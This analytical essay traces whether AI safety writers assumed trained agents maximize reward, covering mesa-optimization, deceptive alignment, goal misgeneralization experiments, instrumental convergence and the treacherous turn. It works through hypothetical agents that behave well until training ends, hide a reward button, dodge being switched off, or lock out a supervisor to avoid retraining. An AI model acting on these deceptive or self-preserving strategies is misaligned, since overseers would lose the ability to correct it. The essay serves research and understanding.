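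Hibbard had also changed his proposal and now rejected hard-wired recognition. His first email (2006) cited a 2004 paper in which the recognizer keeps learning. Agreement from the people it currently recognizes reinforces the recognizer, while human happiness reinforces the machine's other behaviour. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because a machine that values agreement could manufacture that too, for example by making tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

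Hibbard was right that a superintelligence would know what people mean by a smile. But his 2001 design fixes the machine's values before it becomes intelligent, and what it learns afterwards need not change them. His revised design improves on this by continuing to update the machine's values. The machine still has to care about agreement from actual people, though, and Hibbard assumed that the right reinforcement would make it do so.

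Turner's conceptual complaint applies better to Hibbard than to Yudkowsky. Hibbard described reinforcement learning as a framework that "separates an AI's motives from its means to achieve those motives". He assumed that choosing what to reinforce meant choosing what the machine would want, which treats reward as a utility function. But he expected the machine to want people to be happy, so he did not assume it would maximize reward either.

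Hibbard also came close to seeing the problem. In the later email, he described evolution as reinforcement learning in which survival and reproduction reinforce mutations. He later quoted the researcher Eric Baum, who wrote that evolution leads to creatures with innate rewards for things like avoiding pain and winning their parents' approval. If both claims are true, then a reinforcement learning process produced agents that want something other than what it reinforced. Hibbard used the claims only to argue that reinforcement learning is powerful enough to produce intelligence.

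### The army's tanks

Yudkowsky supported his warning with a story that AI researchers had been telling for decades. The US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and found that it classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tried it and got results no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

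The story is almost certainly false. Yudkowsky said that he had never found an original source and that it "might or might not be fact". In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected versions going back to 1992, which differ in nearly every detail. In some, the network distinguished American tanks from Russian ones. In others, it detected the angle of the shadows or the way a lab had developed the film, and in one, the NATO tanks were photographed in sunny Arizona. A version printed in 1992, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Detecting Tanks*, already calls the story a legend. Branwen thinks it probably grew out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a 1960s conference about some early neural network research. Those researchers had assembled their photographs properly, so their network could not have failed in this way.

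Instead, people often cite a network that learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, but its makers trained it badly on purpose to see whether users would notice.

Yudkowsky's argument holds even if the tank story is false, because it rests on the arithmetic of the three-pixel images. Branwen accepts that networks sometimes learn an accidental feature of their training data, but thinks the story exaggerates the danger. The tank network's lack of goals matters more to the dispute over reward. The network shows how a system can learn the wrong concept, but for that mistake to give an agent the wrong goal, someone has to connect learned concepts to the agent's choices, as Hibbard proposed to do.

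### Genomes and brains

Turner shares the evolution analogy with the writers he accused. His essay links to *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* and uses evolution as a counterexample to the inference that selecting agents for reward must produce agents that want it. The example refutes that inference, but reward maximizers might still arise for some other reason. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that the standard that shapes a creature is not inside the creature, so it is very hard to argue that he also thought training on reward produces reward maximizers by definition, unless he never connected the two ideas.

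The connection is easier to miss than it sounds, because evolution differs from the training of a neural network. Selection acts on genomes. A genome builds a brain with a reward system rather than listing what the person will want, and the brain then spends decades learning. Training a network is more like that learning, since each update changes the network that chooses the next action. On this comparison, an AI's reward corresponds to the signal in your brain after a bite of pizza, so we should ask whether people pursue that signal, not whether they pursue fitness.

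The answer is less clear than it is for fitness. Most people avoid heroin even if they believe it would feel wonderful, and few parents would trade their children for a convincing illusion of having them. But Turner guessed, in a footnote, that most people who weren't very hungry would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without eating it than eat it without the pleasure. A reward maximizer, as Turner defines it, would make the same choice. He added that pleasure may not be the same as the brain's reward signal, and took the example to show only that people are weakly motivated by it.

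In the comments under Turner's essay, one critic thought that people were poor evidence for or against his position. Fear of death and the wish to see one's children succeed don't look like products of reward learning alone, the critic argued, so the brain must have other sources of motivation, which a trained network may lack. Another commenter asked why evolutionary fitness had come up when the subject was learning within a lifetime. The critic replied that Turner had raised it, and that it was a much stronger argument for his position than the one about brains.

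The two processes can give an agent reasons to act in opposite ways. One commenter imagined an agent that likes raspberries and knows that it will get a large reward for picking blueberries. If training keeps or discards whole agents, as evolution does, the agent should pick the blueberries so that it survives with its taste for raspberries intact. If training strengthens particular desires, as a brain's learning seems to, the agent should avoid the blueberries in case it comes to prefer them. Methods that update a policy only at the end of an episode may be more like evolution, so the brain isn't always the better comparison.

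Yudkowsky wrote a little about learning within a lifetime. In *Adaptation-Executers* he described a taste bud as a sensor connected to "reinforcement circuitry", which makes the animal want foods similar to the one it has just eaten. On this account, reinforcement creates a desire for food rather than for the reinforcement signal, which is Turner's view. *Thou Art Godshatter* is more ambiguous. It says that early humans worked out "how to get the existing reinforcers". The next lines make clear that Yudkowsky meant calories and sex, but he did not ask whether people want the food or the experience of eating it. His closing list of human desires includes the taste of sugar, which a delusion box could supply, and love for our sons and daughters, which it could not satisfy.

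The analogy is good evidence that Yudkowsky rejected the premise as a general principle, but only slight evidence of how he thought about reinforcement learning. It is even weaker evidence of what his colleagues thought. Muehlhauser and Helm worked at the institute he had co-founded, yet in 2012 they wrote that the only goal of existing reinforcement learning agents was to maximize reward. Bostrom co-edited the book in which the smiley faces appeared, and six years later published the passage in *Superintelligence* about systems that seek to maximize a reward signal. All three could easily have known about the gap between what shapes a mind and what the mind wants, but none of them mentioned it when writing about reinforcement learning. We would expect this if reward maximization was a working assumption, although nothing shows that any of them had made the connection and then forgotten it.

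### Critics of the analogy

Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the 2022 essay, has since argued that evolution is a bad guide to what AI training will produce. Evolution could affect our values only by adjusting the genome, which sets up a learning process, whereas AI developers adjust the network directly. People like ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding, so their learning worked much as one would expect. Mani Hamidi made a related distinction in a talk that SensorimotorAI summarized in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light* (2026). Some processes select among variants, as evolution does, while in others a signal specifies how the learner should change. Hamidi put reinforcement learning in the second group, contrary to what Hibbard had told Yudkowsky. REINFORCE is somewhat harder to classify, because it tries actions at random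 and strengthens the ones that worked.

If these critics are right, early writers who relied on evolution had a poor reason to expect learned goals to differ from training signals. They still expected it, so the criticism does not support Turner's charge. It does weaken the defence in one respect, because the less evolution resembles reinforcement learning, the less we can infer from a writer's remark about genes and cookies how that writer thought reward would affect a robot.

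Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the comparison with AI explicit in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a trained AI will have preferences about as loosely related to its training as our taste for artificial sweeteners is to reproduction. That view conflicts with the reward-maximizer premise, but it doesn't settle what Yudkowsky thought in 2007, when he blamed the gap between what evolution selected for and what organisms want on the stupidity of evolution, and imagined that a human engineer would have closed it.

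## Learned optimizers: the premise denied in print by 2019

Between about 2016 and 2020, several writers on AI risk argued that what shapes a machine's mind can differ from what the machine wants, a distinction Yudkowsky's 2007 essays had not applied to machines. By 2019 they were discussing reward explicitly. Some of them also complained that other people were overlooking this distinction, so their texts support both sides of the dispute.

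### Optimization daemons

LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization* traces the idea of learned optimizers to a mailing-list thread that Wei Dai joined in 2003, and credits Yudkowsky with the article that popularized it, probably in 2016. That article, Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, starts from the claim that heavily optimizing a system can turn it into an optimizer. Yudkowsky's example was again natural selection, and he called humans its "daemons", an early name for learned optimizers.

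Yudkowsky thought something similar could happen inside an AGI. If the AGI heavily optimized one of its own subsystems, the subsystem might become an agent with its own aim, such as maximizing something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. He believed the systems of the time were too weak for this. He suggested precautions for stronger ones, such as optimizing only designs too simple to contain an optimizer.

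In 2007 Yudkowsky imagined that a human engineer would simply write the right goal into a creature. By about 2016 he expected optimization to go wrong inside machines too. But the article doesn't mention reward, and it describes optimization by a finished AGI, not by developers training a network. Someone who believed that reinforcement learning agents seek reward could have read it without changing their mind.

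Paul Christiano came closer to describing ordinary training in *Open question*, a post of May 2018. If you search for an algorithm that has made good predictions in the past, you might find an agent that predicts well only because it has realized that "only good predictors survive". When conditions change, it may start making predictions that serve its own goals and harm you. Such an agent would pursue a good score only as a means to those goals. Christiano said he didn't know whether this was a real problem. He asked whether the smallest circuit that performs a task could ever be such an agent. He suspected not, because if the agent's reasoning about whether to predict well always ends in "yes", a smaller circuit could leave that reasoning out.

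### Base objective and mesa-objective

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (June 2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the terms now used for learned optimizers. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible network weights. A trained network might be one too, if it has learned to compare plans. They call the training process the base optimizer, and a network that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). They wanted this term to replace "daemon", which they thought made people picture something human.

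Each has its own objective. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects a network, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. The mesa-objective is the criterion by which the network selects its outputs. If we write B for the base objective and M for the mesa-objective, the paper's formula for how they relate is

θ* = arg max(θ) E[B(π(θ))], where π(θ) = arg max(π) E[M(π | θ)]

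Here θ is the network's weights and π(θ) is the policy they produce. The left-hand part describes training, which searches for the weights whose policy does best by B. The right-hand part describes a network that acts in whatever way does best by M. M enters the left-hand part only through the policy, so two networks that behave alike in training get the same score even if their objectives differ.

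Hubinger and colleagues deny in several places that training on a reward yields an agent with that goal. They write that the mesa-objective "is not specified directly by the programmers", and that a mesa-optimizer "might optimize for something other than the specified reward function". In their introduction, they also leave open whether a trained system pursues any goal at all. They could not have written this if they thought that trained agents pursue their reward by definition, so none of the five held that view by June 2019.

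"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a network pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but would differ from it on other inputs. The standard example is Mikulik's maze agent, which learned to seek red things instead of exits. The paper also describes several cleaning robots. One values the number of times it has swept a dusty floor, so it scatters the dust and sweeps again. Another values the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner, so it starts vacuuming up the soil of a potted plant. A third wants as little stuff as possible to exist, and cleans diligently because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt.

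Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect goals like these. Many objectives usually fit the training data, but only a few of them are right. Substitutes also take less computation to pursue, much as sweetness did for Yudkowsky's early brains. A child who dislikes pain needn't work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A robot that pursues a substitute only has to model how its actions affect that substitute, while one that pursues the base objective may also have to model how the substitute affects the base objective. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it will probably reach the simpler arrangement first.

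None of these robots is a reward maximizer, and neither is the maze agent that learns what its trainers intended. The base objective in the maze is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and an agent that has fully adopted it heads for the blue doors. Its goal is to reach doors, so it would have no reason to press a button that delivered the reward without one. But if the base objective is the expected return, an agent that had adopted it would press the button. Hubinger and colleagues use both descriptions. They didn't need to choose, because they were arguing that training may produce neither kind of agent. They clearly deny that training on reward automatically produces reward maximizers, but they give little help in judging how often it would.

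### Deceptive alignment

The paper treats it as plausible that, with enough training in varied environments, a network would have to represent the base objective in full. It could do so in two ways. Training might adjust the network's own objective until it matches the base objective. Or the network might learn the base objective as a fact about its situation, as an employee learns what the boss likes, and keep pursuing a different one.

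The second possibility leads to what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. They illustrate it with an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training scores the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training takes place during the first two. If the agent goes to B in either of those, an update will make it want A from then on. An agent that knows all this can reach B only once if it goes there in the first episode, but three times if it goes to A in both training episodes and so keeps its goal. It therefore behaves well until training is over.

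For this to happen, according to the paper, three conditions must hold:

1. The agent's objective extends across updates to its weights, so that it cares about what its later versions achieve.
2. The agent can model the fact that training is selecting it for a particular base objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. The agent expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, because training will end or because it can do something to end it.

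An agent that fails the first condition has no reason to protect its goal, so it goes to B. An agent that fails the second sees no reason to give up B in the current episode. An agent that fails the third never gains anything by holding back.

During training, a deceptively aligned agent would look just like a reward maximizer, since both work out what earns reward and do it. But the deceptive agent seeks reward only to keep its goal from being changed, so it would stop once nobody could change that goal, while a reward maximizer would continue.

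The paper also describes "corrigible alignment," an outcome closer to the reward-maximizer premise. In this case, training changes the network's objective so that it points to whatever the network has learned about the base objective. Such an agent would pursue its best estimate of what training scored. Hubinger and colleagues thought deception was more likely. By the time a network has a good model of the base objective, it may already be scoring well by deception, and training would then do little to change its objective. They called the analysis speculative and offered no experiments because they expected mesa-optimizers to arise mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

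### Other statements from 2019 and 2020

Mikulik, one of the paper's five authors, restated its central idea for a wider audience in *Utility ≠ Reward*, which grew out of a talk at a summer school in 2019. Mikulik wrote that, in general, a reinforcement learning agent's policy is not optimizing for its reward. Even if we proved that some reward was safe to maximize, we would still have to get an agent to adopt it. This directly denies the premise. But Mikulik also wrote that the distinction between reward and an agent's goal is crucial for clear thinking about alignment "yet is rarely drawn". That remark is strong evidence for Turner, because Mikulik knew the field and had no stake in the dispute, which began three years later.

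In the comments under the essay, one reader raised a question the essay leaves out, wondering what would happen if an agent could see its reward during training. The reader compared this to a small light in the corner of our vision that came on whenever we did something that increased the number of our descendants. The reader expected such an agent to be more likely to form goals about the reward itself, and therefore to tamper with whatever produced it. Another reader had been thinking about the same experiment and soon published a proposal for it. Both were predicting that a particular training setup might encourage reward-seeking, rather than assuming that trained agents seek reward by definition.

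Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had made the point earlier in 2019. A section of his report *Reframing Superintelligence* is titled "Reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents". Drexler distinguished the developers, the training system and the agents it produces. The training system runs agents, records the results and generates better controllers for them. It gives out rewards but does not seek them. He wrote that rewards guide the agents' training and are "not sources of value" for them.

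He supported this with examples from current practice. When DeepMind trained agents on several Atari games at once, researchers couldn't add up the scores as if they measured a common utility, and had to keep rescaling them so that they were useful for learning. Training systems also pool experience from many copies of an agent, and some copies may take actions that lower their own reward but help the others learn. These facts show that designers don't use reward as a utility function. They are weaker evidence about what a trained agent wants, because an agent could come to value a rescaled signal as easily as a raw one.

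Drexler did not think that any of this made reinforcement learning safe. His example was a system with internet access and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might bet against a share price and then crash a power grid. He also wrote that discussions of AI safety "sometimes treat RL systems as agents that seek to maximize reward". Like Mikulik's remark, this is testimony that others made the assumption, from someone who rejected it. But Drexler wrote only "sometimes" and named nobody. When a reader pointed out the passage to Turner, Turner acknowledged that Drexler had made these points well before him.

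Matthew Barnett departed further from the premise. Hubinger and colleagues were mostly concerned with networks that search for ways to achieve an objective. Barnett's key-collecting network of December 2019 hardly needs to search, since it could follow a wall until it saw a key. The following month he argued that such a network's failures in a new setting need not come from an internal search with the wrong objective. If he was right, some trained agents have no mesa-objective to compare with the reward. Mikulik later moved in the same direction, and regretted that Hubinger's group had named its idea after optimization when "learned goal-directedness" would have been clearer.

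Richard Ngo's series *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) comes closest to Turner's formulation. Ngo called the objective function the most powerful tool we have for shaping an AI. He wrote that "samples drawn from it shape that agent's motivations and cognition", rather than the function itself defining those motivations. He concluded that we should worry less about the extreme optima of our objective functions, because an agent will never encounter them in training and they would probably involve tampering anyway. Ngo had made most of Turner's argument two years before Turner did, including the advice to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize. When Ngo quoted the passage to him, Turner agreed with it but thought it too mild to correct the mistakes he saw others making.

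The two still disagreed about what this meant for designing reward functions. Ngo thought that gradually improving them remains one of the best ways to move an agent towards the thinking we want, and that we have very few others. Turner answered that nobody knows which rewards produce which thinking, so nobody can tell whether a change to a reward function is an improvement.

### Is reward an "objective"?

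Turner objected to the word "objective" in *Risks from Learned Optimization* and to the paper's reasoning.

Turner also questioned the word "objective". He suggested that "cognitive-update-generator" would describe the base objective better, and compared calling reward an objective to calling a blue cake red. Van Merwijk replied that this was a matter of terminology, and that people speak metaphorically when they say the base optimizer is "trying" to achieve its objective. Hubinger added that designers often do structure reward functions as objectives, and that anyone who had AIXI could directly build an agent that maximizes one. Turner again treated AIXI as an exception.

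Van Merwijk has the stronger argument. The paper defines the base objective as the criterion by which training selects a network, and gives the network's own criterion a different name, so a reader who keeps to those definitions can't confuse the two. But van Merwijk's repeated corrections about wireheading suggest that some readers didn't keep to them, and he granted that calling reward an objective may not convey the mechanism.

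Turner's complaint about the paper's reasoning is more serious. He thought the paper is mostly about which networks training would select, when it should be about which computations each update strengthens. The trash robot shows why this can matter. Suppose it scores each action by adding u if the action will put trash in the bin and v if it will make the supervisor press the reward button. In training, binning the trash always leads to both results. The robot chooses between binning the trash and wandering off with the same formula as before. If u is 1 and v is 0, it bins the trash 73 percent of the time, and one rewarded binning raises both weights by 0.27. A second robot with u at 0 and v at 1 behaves identically, earns the same rewards and receives the same updates.

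If each robot is then offered a choice between binning trash for no reward and getting the reward with no trash in the bin, the first picks the trash 73 percent of the time and the second 27 percent. Further training on the original task changes neither figure, because every update changes u and v by the same amount. If we ask only which robot training would select, the answer is that it could be either, but following the updates also shows that the outcome depends on what the robot cared about at the start. Turner's question is therefore different from the one about selection, and worth asking, though the example doesn't vindicate his forecast, since v grows just as fast as u once the robot has noticed that the supervisor's press follows.

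"Risks from Learned Optimization" considers the effects of updates more than Turner's skim of it suggested. Its argument that gradient descent will find substitute goals first depends on the order in which small changes improve performance. The paper also warns that an update after a failed deception might improve the network's planning instead of correcting its goal, so that it gets caught less often.

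Hubinger and colleagues do, however, make a related assumption when they argue that deception is likelier than genuine alignment. They assume that training converges on behaviour that is optimal for the base objective, and infer that the network must somehow have learned what that objective is. But training often stops far short of the optimum, and a network may do well without knowing what its trainers are scoring. Turner's criticism therefore gives us some reason to think deceptive alignment is less likely than they argue, but no reason to think they expected trained agents to want reward.

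### The coin at the end of the level

In 2019 the maze agent was still a thought experiment. Lauro Langosco and colleagues built working versions in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives the only reward, 10, and ends the episode. In training, the researchers always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin placed at random. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

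The reward function correctly rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, which distinguishes the result from specification gaming. The agent had learned a goal that matched the reward throughout training but not afterward. The researchers also trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin was placed randomly. The more often it was, the more reliably the agents went for the coin.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and measured how much the coin's position had to vary during training. An agent that had only seen the coin at the far end typically ignored one in the middle of the level. When they placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20 percent of the level during training, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. This small change to the training levels gave the agent a different goal, even though the reward stayed the same.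 *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard agent that still made the mistake after 200 million steps of training on 100,000 levels. A second agent learned to go for the coin by continuing to train in the new levels without any information about reward.

Langosco and colleagues also tried a game much like Barnett's. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes how their agent earned reward by collecting keys and using them to open boxes. In training there were more boxes than keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent kept skilfully collecting keys long after it had enough. The paper says that people often describe a reinforcement learning agent's goal as maximizing reward, and that this makes it hard to reason about how the agent will behave on new tasks. It adopts the 2019 distinction instead.

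These experiments confirm that an agent can competently pursue something other than what its reward function rewards. They are much less informative about whether agents come to want reward. The moved coin still gave a reward of 10, so the CoinRun agent missed out on reward whenever it ran past the coin. But an agent that wanted reward, and had learned to expect it at the wall, would have run past the coin too. To tell whether the agent wanted reward, the researchers would have had to let it know that the source of reward had moved, as in the test with the button and the lever. An agent that knows only the inside of a video game can't understand that information. It also has no way to get the reward without the coin, so it never faces the choice between them that defines a reward maximizer.

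In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues instead suggest that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. An agent rewarded for a task might learn to value either the task or the reward signal, and both goals are consistent with its training as long as it can't tamper with the signal. On this view, a reward maximizer is another agent that learned the wrong goal, like the CoinRun agent that ran to the wall. Testing whether training favours that particular wrong goal requires agents that understand where their rewards come from, and nobody was running such tests in CoinRun in 2021.

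## Which classical risk arguments need a reward maximizer

If training never produced an agent that wants reward, some classical arguments about AI risk would fail. Others would be unaffected, because they require only an agent that wants something and plans ahead to get it.

We can test whether an argument needs a reward maximizer by replacing the premise that the agent maximizes reward with a weaker one, either that it has learned some long-term goal or only that it has learned some habits. If the conclusion still follows, the argument doesn't depend on reward maximization, whatever its author believed about training.

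### Three robots at an open door

Three hypothetical trash robots finished training with identical records. All of them reliably put trash in the bin, and someone has just unlocked the door to the reward button.

The reward robot picks actions because they bring reward. It goes to the button and presses it, as the planner did, and it has a strong reason to stop the supervisor from taking the button away.

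Turner expected a cleaning robot that wants trash in the bin to leave the button alone, because pressing it would change what the robot cares about. Quintin Pope told Turner that the robot would probably still want control of the button, so that nobody could use it to change the robot's values. Pope called this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

Whether the cleaning robot hides the button depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose it has 100 steps left and bins a piece of trash every five. Halfway through, the supervisor may use the button to retrain it to dust shelves, after which it would bin no more trash. If the robot leaves the button alone, it will bin 20 pieces without the retraining and 10 with it, or 20 − 10p on average, where p is the probability of retraining. Hiding the button takes two steps and leaves time for 19 pieces, so it is better when p is above 10 percent. A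 robot that cares only about the next ten steps wouldn't hide the button, because it would bin one piece instead of two and the retraining would come too late to matter to it.

So a supervisor who sees a robot take the reward button can't conclude that it wants reward. A robot that wants reward will take the button to press it, but the cleaning robot will also take it, to put it in a cupboard.

The habit robot picks up trash when it sees it and walks to the bin when it is holding trash, without comparing futures. The open door doesn't change what it does unless it once pressed the button by chance and the reward made that a habit.

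Habits can still make a robot resist being switched off. Suppose that during training, the supervisor comes over to switch the robot off after ten steps of each 20-step episode. A robot that stands still when the supervisor arrives has binned two pieces by then. One that happens to spend a step dodging behind a table has time to bin a third, so REINFORCE strengthens dodging. The robot ends up avoiding anyone who reaches for its switch, without any goal or any idea of what the switch does. It won't resist if the supervisor switches it off by phone, whereas the cleaning robot, if it understood phones, might hide the phone as well.

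### Arguments about the reward signal

The argument that an agent will seize its reward channel has three premises: the agent picks actions for the reward they bring, it understands that controlling the signal would bring more, and it is able to take control. This argument applies only to the reward robot. By Pope's reasoning, the cleaning robot would also try to seize the button, but that conclusion rests on different premises and calls for a different precaution. A credible promise not to retrain the cleaning robot would remove its motive, but the same promise wouldn't stop the reward robot.

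Bostrom's case against reinforcement learning rests on the same premise. He argues that the method can't give a superintelligence good values because it creates systems that seek reward and end up wireheading. That conclusion doesn't follow if the method instead creates systems with some learned goal. The robot might learn to value tidy rooms, which would be fine, or full bins, which could lead it to throw out groceries.

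Without the assumption that trained agents maximize reward, the remaining argument is that reinforcement learning may instil bad values and that nobody knows how to rule this out. This is a serious worry, but it calls for research into which rewards produce which goals, whereas Bostrom's version was a reason to look for an alternative to reinforcement learning.

Turner points out in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that certain safety proposals also presuppose an AI motivated by its training signal. Turner's example is debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge and training rewards the winner. If the debaters don't care about winning, the proposal needs another reason to expect them to argue honestly.

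### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence assumes an agent with a final goal that extends into the future, and none of its premises mentions reward. The argument predicts behavior like that of the cleaning robot that hides the button, but it doesn't apply to the habit robot.

Turner made a similar distinction in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Turner thought the tendency to seek power came from choosing among outcomes. If an agent grades its actions directly, rather than as means to something else, there is no convergence on seeking power "without further assumptions". Turner's example was an agent that does whatever it predicts a human would approve of. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that people approve of actions partly because of what those actions achieve, so such an agent might in effect be pursuing outcomes. The objection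 also applies to habits, because a robot whose habits are subtle enough to track long-term consequences in every situation would be hard to tell from one with a goal.

A long-term goal may not be enough, though. The philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that often go under the same name in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Arguments for catastrophe need the last claim, but Thorstad thinks their defenders mostly establish the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure of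 getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

Dropping the reward-maximizer premise does weaken the argument that an agent would try to take over. An agent like AIXI values only reward, so it has no other values that could count against taking over. An agent that learned its goals piecemeal might have such values, and the argument then needs a further reason to think that one goal will override the rest.

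An agent that places a negative value on disempowering humans will sometimes do it anyway, if it gains enough. Suppose the cleaning robot values each binned piece at 1 and locking the supervisor out of the room at −50. The supervisor will certainly retrain the robot halfway through its remaining time unless the robot spends two steps locking the door. With 100 steps left, locking the door lets the robot bin 9 more pieces, so it leaves the door open. With 1,000 steps left, it could bin 99 more, so it locks the door. Thorstad calls this rapid swamping, and doubts that training will produce agents with values so lopsided that they disempower humans this way. He notes that no known case of a trained system learning the wrong goal comes close. That is true, but most of those systems were playing simple video games and had no opportunity to disempower anyone, so they are poor evidence in either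 direction.

The early writers mostly assumed that agents would be single-minded. Omohundro's chess machine, for example, had a utility function, which already determines how much it values everything besides chess. Their argument depends on the agent maximizing something, but that need not be reward.

### A badly written objective

In another classical argument, people write down a slightly wrong objective and a powerful AI pursues it to the extreme, causing a disaster. Stuart Russell imagined asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Whether this argument holds depends on whether people wrote the objective into the AI itself or into the reward used to train it.

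Suppose a designer wants a clean floor but writes a formula that counts how many times trash falls into the bin. If that formula is a planner's utility function, the planner is built to pursue it. Tipping out the bin and dropping the trash back in takes, say, two steps per piece, so in 100 steps the planner can score 50 that way and only 20 by cleaning. It will therefore tip out the bin at the first opportunity. This argument works without involving training or reward.

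If the same formula is a reward function, the result depends on what training produced. The reward robot goes to the button and ignores the bin. The cleaning robot might have learned to want a clean floor, so it would have no reason to use the loophole. The habit robot tips out the bin only if it happened to discover the trick in training. To get a robot that tips out the bin all day because it wants trash to fall as often as possible, we have to assume that training made the formula the robot's goal. Shah and Krasheninnikov's 2019 sentence relies on that assumption rather than on the reward-maximizer premise.

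A milder version of the argument needs neither assumption. A wrong reward function reinforces the wrong behaviour whenever the agent comes across it in training. In one case that Thorstad cites, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. An agent that acts purely from habit can fail in this way, but it doesn't take the error to extremes that training never reached.

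In reply to Russell's story, Thorstad gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked if it would infect people with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad concludes that misspecified goals are dangerous mainly in machines too primitive to understand what we mean. His test shows that the model understood, but a chatbot's answer about what it would do is weak evidence of what an agent would do. Thorstad also tested an instruction given to a finished model, whereas a wrong reward function shapes the weights during training, and those weights determine whether the model will act on what we mean.

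Even a wrong utility function doesn't lead to catastrophe by itself. Turner said on AXRP that the usual reasoning about imperfect measures explains why an AI with a proxy goal would do somewhat badly by our standards, but not "why you should expect to do so poorly that you just die". Turner's answer at the time was that the AI would also seek power. The argument from bad objectives therefore depends on instrumental convergence to reach catastrophe, so it also requires the AI to have a long-term goal.

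### The treacherous turn and deceptive alignment

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned of a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. We can reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. The AI has a long-term goal that people would obstruct if they knew about it.
2. It understands that for now they could switch it off or change it.
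3. It expects to be able to stop them later.
4. It gains more by waiting than it loses.

So the AI behaves well until it no longer has to, and its good record is weak evidence of what it will do then. Its goal could be reward or something else. The reward robot might obediently put trash in the bin for months and then barricade itself in with the button. The cleaning robot might leave the button alone until the supervisor goes on holiday. The habit robot can't wait for an opportunity like this, so tests of its behaviour are a fair guide to what it will do in similar situations.

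Deceptive alignment applies the same idea to training, but a reward maximizer doesn't fit the argument, because it does what training rewards in order to get the reward and has no other goal to hide. If training reliably produced reward maximizers, deceptive alignment would be rare. Turner's forecast therefore rules out an alternative to deceptive alignment without challenging its premises.

Turner nevertheless rejects a prominent argument for expecting scheming, for a different reason. The researcher Joe Carlsmith had argued that an agent needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward honestly, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since every such goal gives it a reason to perform well in training. Because more possible goals lead to scheming, the argument goes, we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*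 quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Pope, who point out that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks will memorize their training examples and fail on new ones, because far more functions do that than generalize correctly. In practice, networks often generalize well.

In Yudkowsky's three-pixel example, only one of the eight sortings that fit the trainer's labels is right. Training doesn't pick among them at random, so a network's chance of being right isn't necessarily one in eight.

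Hubinger answered that his own counting arguments counted settings of a network's weights, or weighted hypotheses by their simplicity, and were never about functions. Turner replied that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to count in it, which Hubinger had accepted, and that the simplicity weighting has even less to do with real networks. Turner is right that the simple count is nearly worthless. But the 2019 argument by Hubinger and colleagues about the order in which a network learns things doesn't rely on it, so the case for deceptive alignment is weaker but still has some support.

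### The theorem about optimal policies

Turner had spent years on a mathematical version of instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, asked what the best policies for different reward functions have in common. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a finite set of states in which the agent sees everything and each action leads, perhaps with some randomness, to a next state. They measure an agent's power in a state s by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

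POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V(s) is the return of the best policy that starts there, γ is the discount rate, and E averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is switched off stays in one state forever and collects the same reward r at every step. Its V is r/(1 − γ), so the formula reduces to the average of r, which gives a power of 0.5. A robot that can still move into any one of nine final states, and stay there, will choose the best of them. Its power is the average value of the best of nine such numbers, which is 0.9.

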